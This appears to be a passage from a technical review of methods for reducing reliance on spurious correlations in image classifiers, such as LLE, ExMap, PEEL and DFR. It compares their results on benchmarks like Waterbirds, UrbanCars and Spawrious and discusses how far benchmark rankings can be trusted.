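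The harm depended partly on what replaced the hidden patches. On CelebA, setting them to zero made worst-group accuracy 17% lower, in relative terms, than the uncompressed model's, while a greyscale fill made it 5.9% higher. MaskTune also sets hidden pixels to zero, so its results might change with a different fill.

Hiding regions can work very well if someone knows which region to keep. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) uses a segmentation model to isolate the main object before classifying it, and reports up to 100% accuracy on UrbanCars. Isolating the car removes both shortcuts, the scene and the extra object. But the method requires information about which segment is the car, and MaskTune is designed to work without that kind of information.

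### Random patches

Li and colleagues tested Cutout and CutMix, two standard methods that alter a randomly placed region of each training image. Cutout hides a square. CutMix pastes in a rectangle from another training image and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image fills. They also tested CF+F augmentation, which uses object masks to edit foreground and background separately.

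| Method | BG gap | CoObj gap | BG+CoObj gap | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 | 97.8% |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 | 96.6% |
| CF+F augmentation | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 | 96.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 | 96.7% |
| ERM, for comparison | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 97.6% |

Cutout made almost no difference. It changed each of ERM's three gaps by less than that gap's spread, which *Sebra* lists as 1.4, 5.1 and 5.3 points. A random square rarely hides the co-occurring object and cannot cover all of the background around the car.

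CutMix made the network rely much more on the background. Accuracy fell to 51.6% when only the background was mismatched and to 10.1% when both cues were. The mixed labels probably explain this. Suppose CutMix covers 30% of an urban image with a piece of forest road from a country image. The training target is then 70% urban and 30% country. If the piece contains no car, the network can match the 30% only by using the scenery. Most rectangles contain some scenery, while many miss the car or the small object.

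CF+F augmentation closed the CoObj gap but left the BG gap almost unchanged. Li and colleagues count the BG gap's change from −15.3 to −16.0 as an increased reliance on the background, although the change is smaller than the spread in ERM's results. The network's accuracy was 80.8% with only the background mismatched and 77.4% with both cues mismatched, so the co-occurring object now had little effect on accuracy. This is also why the BG+CoObj gap narrowed by almost 50 points even though the background shortcut remained.

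### Replacing both cues: Last Layer Ensemble

Replacing a cue may teach a network more than deleting it. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested deletion on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, by erasing one kind of object from images with exactly two kinds and filling the hole with generated scenery. The drop in score for objects with unusual neighbours shrank only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly. The paper argues that a network learns to ignore context by seeing it vary, and that an object shown alone is still unlike one shown with unusual neighbours. The test was mild because it edited less than a third of the training images.

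Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble (LLE), which varies the context. On UrbanCars, it makes two kinds of edited training image, one with a background from the other class and one with an object from the other class. Li and colleagues found that training one classifier on all the images can be a problem, because an edit for one shortcut can strengthen another. On ImageNet, for example, repainting photographs in a different style to hide their textures made the watermarks stand out more.

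LLE therefore uses a shared network with several output layers. One output layer trains on unedited images, one on images with new backgrounds and one on images with new objects. A further layer, the shift classifier, learns to recognise which kind of edit an image has had. For a new image x, LLE combines the class scores z_d from the output layers according to the shift classifier's probabilities:

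$$z(x) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid x)\, z_d(x)$$

Take an urban car on a forest road, with positive scores meaning "urban". Suppose the layer for unedited images follows the forest and gives −3, the background layer gives +2 and the object layer gives −2. A plain average is −1, which is wrong. If the shift classifier gives the background layer a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the total is

$$0.1 \cdot (-3) + 0.8 \cdot 2 + 0.1 \cdot (-2) = 1.1$$

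and the answer is right. The shift classifier has to pay attention to backgrounds and objects to do its job, so Li and colleagues stop its training signal from reaching the shared network. Otherwise the network might learn the shortcuts from it.

LLE was 94.6% accurate when the background was mismatched, 94.0% when the object was, and 90.8% when both were. ERM was 28.4% accurate when both were mismatched. LLE was the only method in the table above that nearly closed all three gaps.

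Li and colleagues tested individual parts of LLE on ImageNet. Adding a watermark to the images lowered LLE's accuracy by 6.2 points, or by 17.8 when a plain average replaced the shift classifier. Stylised images lowered it by 61 points, or by 67 with a single output layer. Both losses on stylised images are large, so LLE is far from removing the reliance on texture.

LLE benefited from a good deal of information about UrbanCars. Its two edits match exactly the two cues built into the dataset, and the images come with the masks needed to make those edits. LLE used no group labels in training, but Li and colleagues decided when to stop training each method by its worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels.

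### Heatmaps as a source of group labels

ExMap, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, makes heatmaps like MaskTune but doesn't hide anything. It assumes that heatmaps differ in recognisable ways depending on which cues a network used, sorts the images by their heatmaps, and uses the result in place of group labels:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Make a heatmap for each validation image.
3. Cluster the heatmaps.
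4. Treat each combination of class and cluster as a group.
5. Pass these groups to a method that needs group labels, usually DFR.

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the network's output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. If neuron k contributes z_kl to the total input z_l of neuron l in the next layer, it receives the relevance

$$R_k = \sum_{l} \frac{z_{kl}}{z_l + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_l)}\, R_l$$

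where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. For example, if a neuron has relevance 2 and its inputs contributed 3 and −1, the inputs receive relevances of about 3 and −1. Negative values mark evidence against the predicted class. If a network labels a car "urban" because of an alley, a cow in the same picture may therefore have negative relevance, which could help the clustering to separate mismatched images from matched ones.

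Chakraborty and colleagues tested ExMap on two versions of UrbanCars that each count only one shortcut, and then on the full dataset. GEORGE, a similar method, clusters the network's internal features instead of heatmaps. The one-shortcut columns give worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Only the background counted | Only the object counted | BG gap | CoObj gap | BG+CoObj gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
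| ERM | 55.6% | 50.8% | −8.2 | −14.2 | −69.0 |
| DFR with true group labels | 77.5% | 84.7% | −4.6 | −5.4 | −14.2 |
| DFR with GEORGE's groups | 69.1% | 76.9% | −7.0 | −15.4 | −63.4 |
| DFR with ExMap's groups | 71.4% | 79.2% | −5.9 | −9.9 | −30.7 |

ExMap beat GEORGE by only about two points on each one-shortcut version, but it narrowed the BG+CoObj gap far more. It also narrowed all three gaps, whereas DFR, given true labels only for the background, widened the CoObj gap to −29.2. Clustering can in principle separate images by several cues at once, while the early mistakes that JTT and EIIL collect tend to reveal only one.

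Some of ExMap's gain may come from the validation images, which are balanced, so retraining on them should help even with poor group labels. But GEORGE's weak result suggests that good group labels still matter. Running DFR on the same images with only class labels would be a useful control.

ExMap's average accuracy on Waterbirds also fell the least when the researchers removed the backgrounds from the test images. It fell from 96.0% to 78.5%, compared with a fall from 94.6% to 64.7% for DFR with true labels and from 98.1% to 44.2% for ERM.

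### PEEL: replace a cue, check the edit, retrain

PEEL, short for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn, is the method that Alavi built on his additive rule. It looks for the shortcuts a network uses by replacing parts of images and watching the effect. It works in rounds:

1. Propose edits that should not change the label, such as a new background.
2. Apply them to held-out images and let an automatic validator reject any that changed the main object.
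3. Measure how much each type of edit changes the network's margin, and keep the types that have more effect than harmless changes such as flipping or cropping.
4. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining type, and drop the type if too many of them changed the object.
5. Retrain the network with edits applied to every training image.
6. Repeat until no new edit has a clear effect.

On UrbanCars, PEEL found both shortcuts in the first round because replacing the background changed the margin by about 5 and replacing the object changed it by about 4.5, while harmless changes moved it by at most 1.8. After retraining, replacing the background changed 1.0% of predictions, down from 22.9%, and replacing the object changed 0.3%, down from 18.0%.

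Measuring the margin is safer than counting changed predictions. In a test with eight shortcuts on pictures of cats and dogs, replacing one shortcut rarely changed a prediction because the other seven outweighed it. A rule based on changed predictions detected no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the margin rule detected all eight.

The audit guards against edits that change the car but keep the old label, because they teach the network that the car doesn't matter. Suppose the car indicates the label correctly with probability p, and a share δ of the edited images show the wrong type of car. The car then matches the label with probability

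$$p_\delta = p(1 - \delta) + (1 - p)\,\delta$$

With p = 0.99 and δ = 0.041, this is 0.95. If PEEL has replaced the backgrounds but the objects still match the label in 95% of images, the car is no more reliable than the object, and a linear classifier starts to fail when the two disagree. If PEEL replaces both cues, the car is the only predictive cue left, and δ could in theory approach 50%.

If an audit of 50 edits finds no bad ones, the true share of bad edits is below

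$$1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

with 95% confidence. PEEL accepts an edit type if this upper limit is at most 15%. That is lenient when a strong shortcut remains, since the example above allows only 4.1%.

Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a semi-transparent watermark that matches the label in 90% of training images. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Cues replaced in training | Only the background misleading | Only the watermark misleading | Worst group |
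|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not stated | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not stated | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Replacing one cue lowered accuracy on images where only the other cue was misleading, as the additive rule predicts, but still raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points or more. When 5% of Alavi's background replacements also swapped in the wrong type of bird, however, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, below ERM's. His original formula had put the tolerance for such errors at 10%. After seeing this result, he corrected the formula for the small share of waterbirds and got 3%.

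### How PEEL compares on both benchmarks

PEEL can start from a list of edits written by a person, or it can look for candidate edits in the network's mistakes. To find candidates, a vision-language model describes images that the network gets wrong or barely right and images that it gets right with confidence. A language model then lists differences in context that might matter. For urban cars, the list included "rural landscapes" and "animals". PEEL can match these differences to exact edits prepared for the benchmark, or use an image generator to make the edits.

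Alavi compared these versions with other methods, using a pretrained ResNet-50 and averaging over three random seeds.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.1% ± 1.4 | 20.0% ± 1.3 |
| JTT | Validation | 80.6% ± 0.8 | 71.2% ± 4.6 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.3% ± 1.4 | 80.5% ± 1.6 |
| ShortcutProbe | None | 85.6% ± 2.3 | 88.5% ± 0.4 |
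| DFR | Validation | 92.2% ± 0.2 | 86.9% ± 1.0 |
| PEEL, exact edits from a hand-written list | None | 94.0% ± 0.4 | 94.1% ± 0.4 |
| PEEL, exact edits chosen from mistakes | None | 93.5% ± 0.3 | 94.1% ± 1.0 |
| PEEL, automatically generated edits | None | 80.0% ± 0.5 | 72.0% ± 5.2 |

With exact edits, PEEL beat every method that used group labels. Its UrbanCars gaps were −0.5, −2.1 and +0.5, and its in-distribution accuracy was 97.3%, only 1.2 points below ERM. A version that retrained only the last layer reached 89.1% on UrbanCars, so the pretrained network already had most of the features needed for the task.

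The comparison leaves out LLE, the closest competitor, which also replaces backgrounds and objects. Alavi trained every method on the same schedule without tuning any of them individually, and his JTT score on Waterbirds is about six points below the published one. ShortcutProbe retrains the last layer using only class labels for the validation images. It did slightly better than DFR on UrbanCars without any group labels, which shows how much those balanced images can help.

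### Why exact edits have an advantage

Exact and generated edits differ by 14 points on Waterbirds and 22 on UrbanCars. Exact edits are possible because researchers assembled the images from separate parts. Alavi kept the UrbanCars images in layers, so he could put the same car on another road without changing any of the car's pixels. Wang and Lu note that the scenery behind the object is also available, so it doesn't have to be painted in.

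These edits also come from the same source as the test images. If PEEL picks a new scene and a new object at random for each training image, it makes the training set very similar to the balanced test set. Its 94.1% is therefore roughly what ordinary training would achieve on a version of UrbanCars without spurious correlations.

An image generator has to find the car, leave it unchanged and repaint the rest convincingly. In a pilot test, one editor redrew the car in 81% of UrbanCars images, and the validator accepted some of these faulty edits. To prevent this, Alavi used another editor that could paint only outside an automatically generated mask of the object. In the later UrbanCars test, none of the 2,654 accepted edits damaged the car.

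The remaining problem was that many edits didn't change the shortcut. Across the two-shortcut Waterbirds, ordinary Waterbirds and UrbanCars, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the type of background, although some of them were meant to change something else. Suppose a generator manages to switch the background in 20% of training images. The background still matches the car in

$$0.95 \cdot 0.8 + 0.05 \cdot 0.2 = 77\%$$

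of them, so it remains a useful cue. Exact random replacement would reduce the match to 50%. The results also depended on which suggestions the language model made, with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars ranging from 64.8% to 76.8%.

Most photographs don't come in layers, and some shortcuts can't be separated into a layer. In the CelebA photographs, gender and the label both show in the face and hair, so Alavi had no exact edits to use. With generated edits, PEEL scored 42.8% on CelebA, compared with 44.8% for ERM.

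### How much each method has to know

The methods that closed the gaps best on UrbanCars also had the most information about the shortcuts or the images.

| Method | Knowledge of the shortcuts | Other requirements | BG+CoObj gap | ERM's gap in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskTune | None | None | No score | |
| Cutout | None | None in training | −71.4 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | None | None in training | −86.5 | −69.2 |
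| ExMap | None | Class labels for validation images | −30.7 | −69.0 |
| CF+F augmentation | Type of shortcut | Object masks | −19.4 | −69.2 |
| LLE | Number and types | Object masks | −5.9 | −69.2 |
| PEEL, hand-written list | Candidate edits | Separate image layers | +0.5 | −61.4 |
| PEEL, exact edits chosen from mistakes | A library that includes the right edits | Image layers, language and vision models | +1.0 | −61.4 |

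Choosing edits from mistakes was less automatic than it sounds. The library held just three edits (new background, new object, and watermark on or off), so the language model only had to pick out those that fitted its suggestions. PEEL with generated edits needs no such library, but it needs an image editor and several other large models.

*MAVias* came close to LLE without editing images or knowing the shortcuts in advance. It uses text tags that describe each image's contents. Its BG+CoObj gap was −6.7, with a spread of 1.4 points, and its in-distribution accuracy was 92.8%, about four points below LLE's.

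Methods that need no knowledge of the shortcuts rely on an assumption instead. MaskTune assumes that an ERM network concentrates on the shortcut, and Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues call this assumption the method's "most noticeable downfall". Alavi also tested a system in which a second network learned for itself how to edit the images, and CLIP was used to check that the edits left the object intact. The second network painted over the object, CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of those edits, and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 24.0%, hardly better than ERM.

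PEEL's search through mistakes relies on a language model to separate the object from its context. A person supplies a neutral description of the object, but on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, the language model still classified "blonde hair" as context.

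## How far can a ranking on these benchmarks be trusted?

Researchers compare correction methods on Waterbirds and UrbanCars to find out which to use on other data. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked whether the same methods do best on different datasets. They took the published worst-group accuracies of 22 methods from SubpopBench, a code library for such comparisons. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different surroundings. Across all 22 methods, scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Even on Waterbirds and CelebA, scores agreed only mildly.

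The methods were not bunched at the top of either benchmark, which could also have made the rankings disagree by leaving only noise to separate them. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with similar spreads of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

### Three requirements and a measure of difficulty

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of this kind:

1. ERM must fail, meaning that its accuracy differs between groups.
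2. Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
3. The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

Standard deviations are enough to check the first two. The third needs a definition of "similar", and the strength of the correlation between cue and label will not do. A network that sees only greyscale images cannot use a colour shortcut, however well colour predicts the label. Bell and colleagues therefore train the same network twice, once with ERM and once with each image weighted inversely to the size of its group, and compare the two on the worst test group:

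$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here X_wg and Y_wg are the images and labels of the worst group, M_RW is the reweighted network, and M_ERM is the ordinary one. A high K means that much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32. If K is an average per image, as such small values suggest, the reweighted network could get this result by, for example, typically giving the correct label a probability of 75% where the ordinary network gives it 20%, since ln(0.75 / 0.20) ≈ 1.32.

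K changed as expected when Bell and colleagues altered the images. It rose as they strengthened the correlation between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and fell as they added noise to the backgrounds.

For the third requirement, they pair a benchmark with each of the others and plot the correlation between the two sets of scores against the difference in K. The agreement score is how steeply the correlation falls as that difference grows. A score of 0.41 means the correlation falls by about 0.41 for every unit of difference in K.

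| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM's accuracy over groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy over methods | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest agreement scores of the benchmarks tested. ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs for studying backgrounds, fails every requirement. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so reweighting worsened predictions on its worst group. DFR's poor result on NICO++ is therefore weak evidence against using it on a dataset with a strong shortcut, but a good reason not to choose it for a dataset just because some groups do badly.

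The top agreement score is less impressive than it looks. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by copying Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes in place of water and land. They meant it as a check on their measure, since two versions of the same bird task should have the same K and rank methods similarly. But comparing each version with the other adds a data point with zero difference in K and close agreement in rankings, which probably raises both versions' scores.

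And at the top of the table the two versions do not rank methods alike. These are the worst-group accuracies from Bell and colleagues' own runs for four methods:

| Method | Waterbirds | Citybirds |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 87.0% | 88.5% |
| ReWeight | 86.7% | 90.5% |
| ReSample | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Group DRO | 84.8% | 89.5% |

LISA ranks first on Waterbirds and third on Citybirds, while Group DRO moves from fourth to second. The four scores on each dataset lie within 2.4 points of each other. A score of 87% on 642 waterbirds on land has a standard error of 1.3 points, so much of the reordering may be noise. DFR had the best published score on Waterbirds, but LISA came first in the new runs by Bell and colleagues, who followed the same methodology.

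They advise people with a new dataset to calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K and use the method that wins there. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one, and compared it with choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. The advice gave the best result in five cases, including one tie, but never beat the better alternative by more than 1.1 points. On MetaShift, it did 7.7 points worse. On Citybirds, it selected LISA, which had won on the twin benchmark but scored a point less than Group DRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks.

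It seems more useful to know that CRT, ReWeight, ReSample and Group DRO combined high worst-group accuracy with little variation between benchmarks. ReWeight and ReSample only balance the groups.

Bell and colleagues did not test UrbanCars, but it would easily meet the first two requirements. In Li and colleagues' results, ERM's accuracy on the four combinations of matched and mismatched cues has a standard deviation of about 27 points. In Alavi's comparison, the worst-group accuracies of the baseline methods have a standard deviation of about 26 points on UrbanCars and 6 on Waterbirds. UrbanCars is therefore good at separating methods that work from methods that don't, but it is not much use for ranking the ones that work, because its groups have only 125 test images each and a score of 87% has a standard error of three points. Nobody seems to have measured whether UrbanCars agrees with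 similar benchmarks.

### Does a better ordinary score bring a better shifted score?

Many benchmarks test classifiers on images from a new place or source, and ERM often does best on them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that these test sets are flawed because shortcuts still work in them, so ERM's results don't show that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice.

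The cow and camel classifiers show how this can happen. Classifier A uses only the background and is right 95% of the time on ordinary images, while classifier B uses only the animal and is right 90% of the time anywhere. Suppose the background matches the animal in a share q of the images in a new test set. Classifier A then scores q and B still scores 90%. With q = 92%, the test set has shifted, but A wins again. The order reverses only when

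$$q < 0.90$$

So a benchmark can contain a real shift and a real shortcut and still reward the model that uses the shortcut.

Researchers use the term *accuracy on the line* when models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher accuracy on the shifted images. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on a spurious correlation, and show that accuracy on the line should not appear when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks do show it, and Salaudeen and colleagues recommend favoring the few that don't.

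Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that was trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays but learned to detect chest tubes instead, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Testing it on images from another hospital would not reveal this if most of that hospital's patients with collapsed lungs had also been treated already. The network would score well but miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

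*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) compared ordinary accuracy with accuracy under distribution shift for several training methods, running each method ten times and measuring after every epoch. On Waterbirds, models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. This held both for fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks and for linear classifiers trained on the features of a frozen ResNet-50.

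Alavi's scores show the same pattern. In-distribution and worst-group accuracy have a correlation of about −0.93 across the eleven baseline runs in his Waterbirds table, and about −0.82 across thirteen baseline runs on UrbanCars. A method can still improve worst-group accuracy with almost no loss of in-distribution accuracy. On Waterbirds, PEEL with exact edits reached 94.0% on the worst group, and its in-distribution accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 98.0% for ERM.

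Passing this test means that a dataset does not give higher robustness scores to models that rely on the shortcut. Either dataset could still be a poor benchmark in other ways.

Some benchmarks that fail may still contain useful images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched failing benchmarks for subsets where the relation is inverse. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and looked for the selection s of S test images that minimises the correlation over models:

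$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s| = S$$

Here acc_ID is each model's ordinary accuracy and acc_OOD^s is its accuracy on the selected images, both on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%. One of the datasets was Terra Incognita, Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.89 on all 6,122 pictures from a new location, but −0.77 on a selection of 1,000. The selected bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out were mostly centred and in daylight. For chest X-rays, selecting 55,000 of the 71,433 images changed the correlation from 0.86 to −0.60.

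A search for images with an inverse relation might find one by chance, so the researchers chose the images with one set of models and tested the selection on others. Randomly selected images kept a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so difficult or mislabelled pictures alone do not explain the inverse relation. Not every dataset has such subsets. In PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings and drawings, the largest subset with a clearly inverse relation contained 6% of the images.

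This supports scoring by group, as Waterbirds and UrbanCars do. It also suggests that four or eight groups may be too few, because a group such as "waterbird on land" can hide differences between species.

### How DFR moved from last to first

The ranking of methods on UrbanCars depends heavily on the protocol, most clearly for DFR. The table gives accuracy on images where both cues are mismatched, for ERM and for models trained or retrained with labels for both cues.

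| Method | Li and colleagues | Alavi |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.4% | 37.1% |
| Group DRO | 75.2% | 84.3% |
| DFR | 44.5% | 90.6% |

DFR's 90.6% in Alavi's test is comparable with the 44.5%, because both figures are averages over the same two groups. Its worst-group accuracy in that test was 86.9%. DFR came last on these images among the four methods that Li and colleagues gave both sets of labels, but in Alavi's test it beat every other method that used group labels.

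The main difference is the data used to train the new last layer. Li and colleagues' balanced subset of the training data has only about 80 images, all of which the network had already seen, while Alavi's validation set has 125 in every group. Alavi also tuned the penalty on one half of that set and averaged the weights from 20 balanced subsets. Eighty images were probably too few to find the useful features among the 2,048.

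On Waterbirds, the same choice changes DFR's published score by less than three points, probably because even the smallest training group has 56 pictures.

Neither UrbanCars score is wrong. Li and colleagues' figure applies to someone with group labels for the training set and nothing else. Alavi's applies to someone who also has a balanced set of new images, and such a set would be expensive outside a benchmark. Each group with both cues mismatched makes up 0.125% of the training data. To find 125 images of one such group in similar data, a person would have to look through about

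$$\frac{125}{0.00125} = 100{,}000$$

images. A table that lists DFR as needing "validation labels" hides this cost.

The choice of images may not explain all the differences between published results. DFR with true group labels had a BG+CoObj gap of −14.2 in Chakraborty and colleagues' comparison, −3.6 in Alavi's and −45.2 in Li and colleagues'.

A ranking can favour some methods even when all of them are given the same settings. Alavi ran SPARE, which clusters the training images early in training and balances the clusters, both with the settings he used for every method and with those from the SPARE paper. Switching to the paper's settings raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 22.9% to 32.3% but lowered it on CelebA from 45.4% to 20.6%. His CelebA run with those settings was shorter than the original paper's, which may account for some of the loss. Shared settings favour the methods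 they happen to suit, while tuning each method separately favours those with more settings to tune. Researchers can report which approach they used, but they cannot avoid both problems.

### Small, binary and pasted together

Waterbirds and UrbanCars each have two classes and fewer than 10,000 training images, which are made from cut-outs. Li and colleagues call Waterbirds a useful simplified setting. UrbanCars is also simplified, but has one more shortcut.

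*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) responds with a larger comparison, training more than 5,000 models to test eight methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars and its own datasets. One of these, SpuCoSun, is a more realistic dataset with two versions, one where networks learn the shortcut early and one where they learn it later. Methods that infer groups had trouble when the network learned the shortcut late, as one would expect of methods like JTT, which assume that early mistakes reveal the shortcut. The methods also found it harder to bring worst-group accuracy close to average accuracy when the data contained more groups.

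Spawrious replaces the collages with generated pictures of four dog breeds in different places. In the one-to-one version, each breed appears mainly in one location. In the many-to-many version, each breed appears in two locations in training and different ones in testing. Alavi ran both versions in their hardest form. The table shows how many points each method gained over ERM in worst-group accuracy, with his Waterbirds and UrbanCars results for comparison.

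| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | +6.5 | +51.2 | −1.4 | −7.5 |
| ShortcutProbe | +11.5 | +68.5 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Group DRO | +12.2 | +60.5 | +25.0 | +6.1 |
| DFR | +18.1 | +66.9 | +16.8 | +10.0 |
| PEEL, generated edits | +5.9 | +52.0 | +18.1 | +12.4 |

ShortcutProbe had the largest gain of the five methods on UrbanCars but none on Spawrious, where JTT's gains also disappeared. PEEL with generated edits was one of the weakest methods on the two older datasets but the best on the many-to-many version of Spawrious.

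Validation data probably explain much of ShortcutProbe's result. On UrbanCars, the images it uses for retraining come evenly from all eight groups. Spawrious has no official validation set, so Alavi held back a fifth of the training images, which have the same spurious correlations as the rest. The ERM network misclassified at most nine of these images per class, so they contained almost no information about where the shortcut fails. Spawrious is therefore the more realistic test for anyone without a balanced validation set, and the high UrbanCars score seems to result as much from the benchmark's design as from the method.

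A new method also has more room to show an improvement on Spawrious than on Waterbirds. No method in Alavi's comparison exceeded 46.5% on the worst group of Spawrious's many-to-many version, while several exceed 90% on Waterbirds, where label errors leave little room above 93%.

Collages do, however, allow exact control. Bell and colleagues could check K because they could add noise to a background without changing the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues could put the same birds on a grey background, and Alavi could swap a cow for a stop sign and count the changed predictions. Spawrious comes without masks, so Alavi could not make exact edits to it.

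The artificial look of collages is also less of a problem when the network trains on collages. Every bird in Waterbirds has a pasted outline, whether or not its background matches, so the presence of this outline cannot help a network tell waterbirds from landbirds or explain why accuracy is lower on one background than on the other. But results on collages do not show whether a method would find a shortcut that has no clean edges, or one that nobody put there on purpose.

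### Models that never train on the dataset

Large vision-language models answer questions about pictures after training on huge collections of images and text. They are usually tested on Waterbirds without being trained on it, so the 95% correlation in its training set doesn't affect them. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes this point about methods that use CLIP without further training. Their scores on Waterbirds don't measure resistance to the correlation that Sagawa and colleagues built into the dataset.

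Such a model may still have learned from its original training data to associate waterbirds with water. *SpurLens* (2025) asked several open-source models "Is there a waterbird in the image?" and found significant gaps related to the background in all of them. *SpurLens* cautions that the pictures may cause errors simply because they are unlike anything the models have seen. The pasted outline is the same on both backgrounds, so it would not by itself produce a gap. But a duck pasted into a bamboo forest may look stranger than one pasted onto a lake. The defence of collages is also weaker here, because these models have not trained on any.

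The older problem returns once a model is trained on the skewed data. Alavi trained CLIP on his version of Waterbirds with added watermarks, both by fine-tuning the whole network and by fitting a linear classifier to its features. In both cases, correcting one cue changed the average accuracy of each group in the direction his additive rule predicts. On UrbanCars, the linear classifier that Mertia and colleagues fitted to CLIP's features had a worst-group accuracy of only 38.7%. There seem to be no published UrbanCars scores for models that answer questions in text.

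Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a benchmark for such models from natural images. Because nobody can list every correlation in the training data of a large model, they started from its mistakes:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might explain, and human annotators accepted 194 of them.
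3. For each one, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer.
4. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the cue.

This left 124 correlations. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, but the model answers that it is raining. The cues are much more varied than a background and a fire hydrant, and most are useful in ordinary pictures.

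All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested did worse on the 124 original questions than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. The best scored 35.0%. The same models scored 68% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the cues, because the benchmark contains only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong. GPT-4o itself came last, with 17.3%. The other models also scored low, and the best of them got 50.5% on the generated pictures with the cue. Their scores are more informative, but these models may share GPT-4o's weaknesses for reasons unrelated to the cue. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

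When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for misleading features before answering, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points. Fine-tuning changed both scores more. After a small Qwen model was trained on generated pictures for some of the correlations, its accuracy on about 25 original questions with other correlations rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points.
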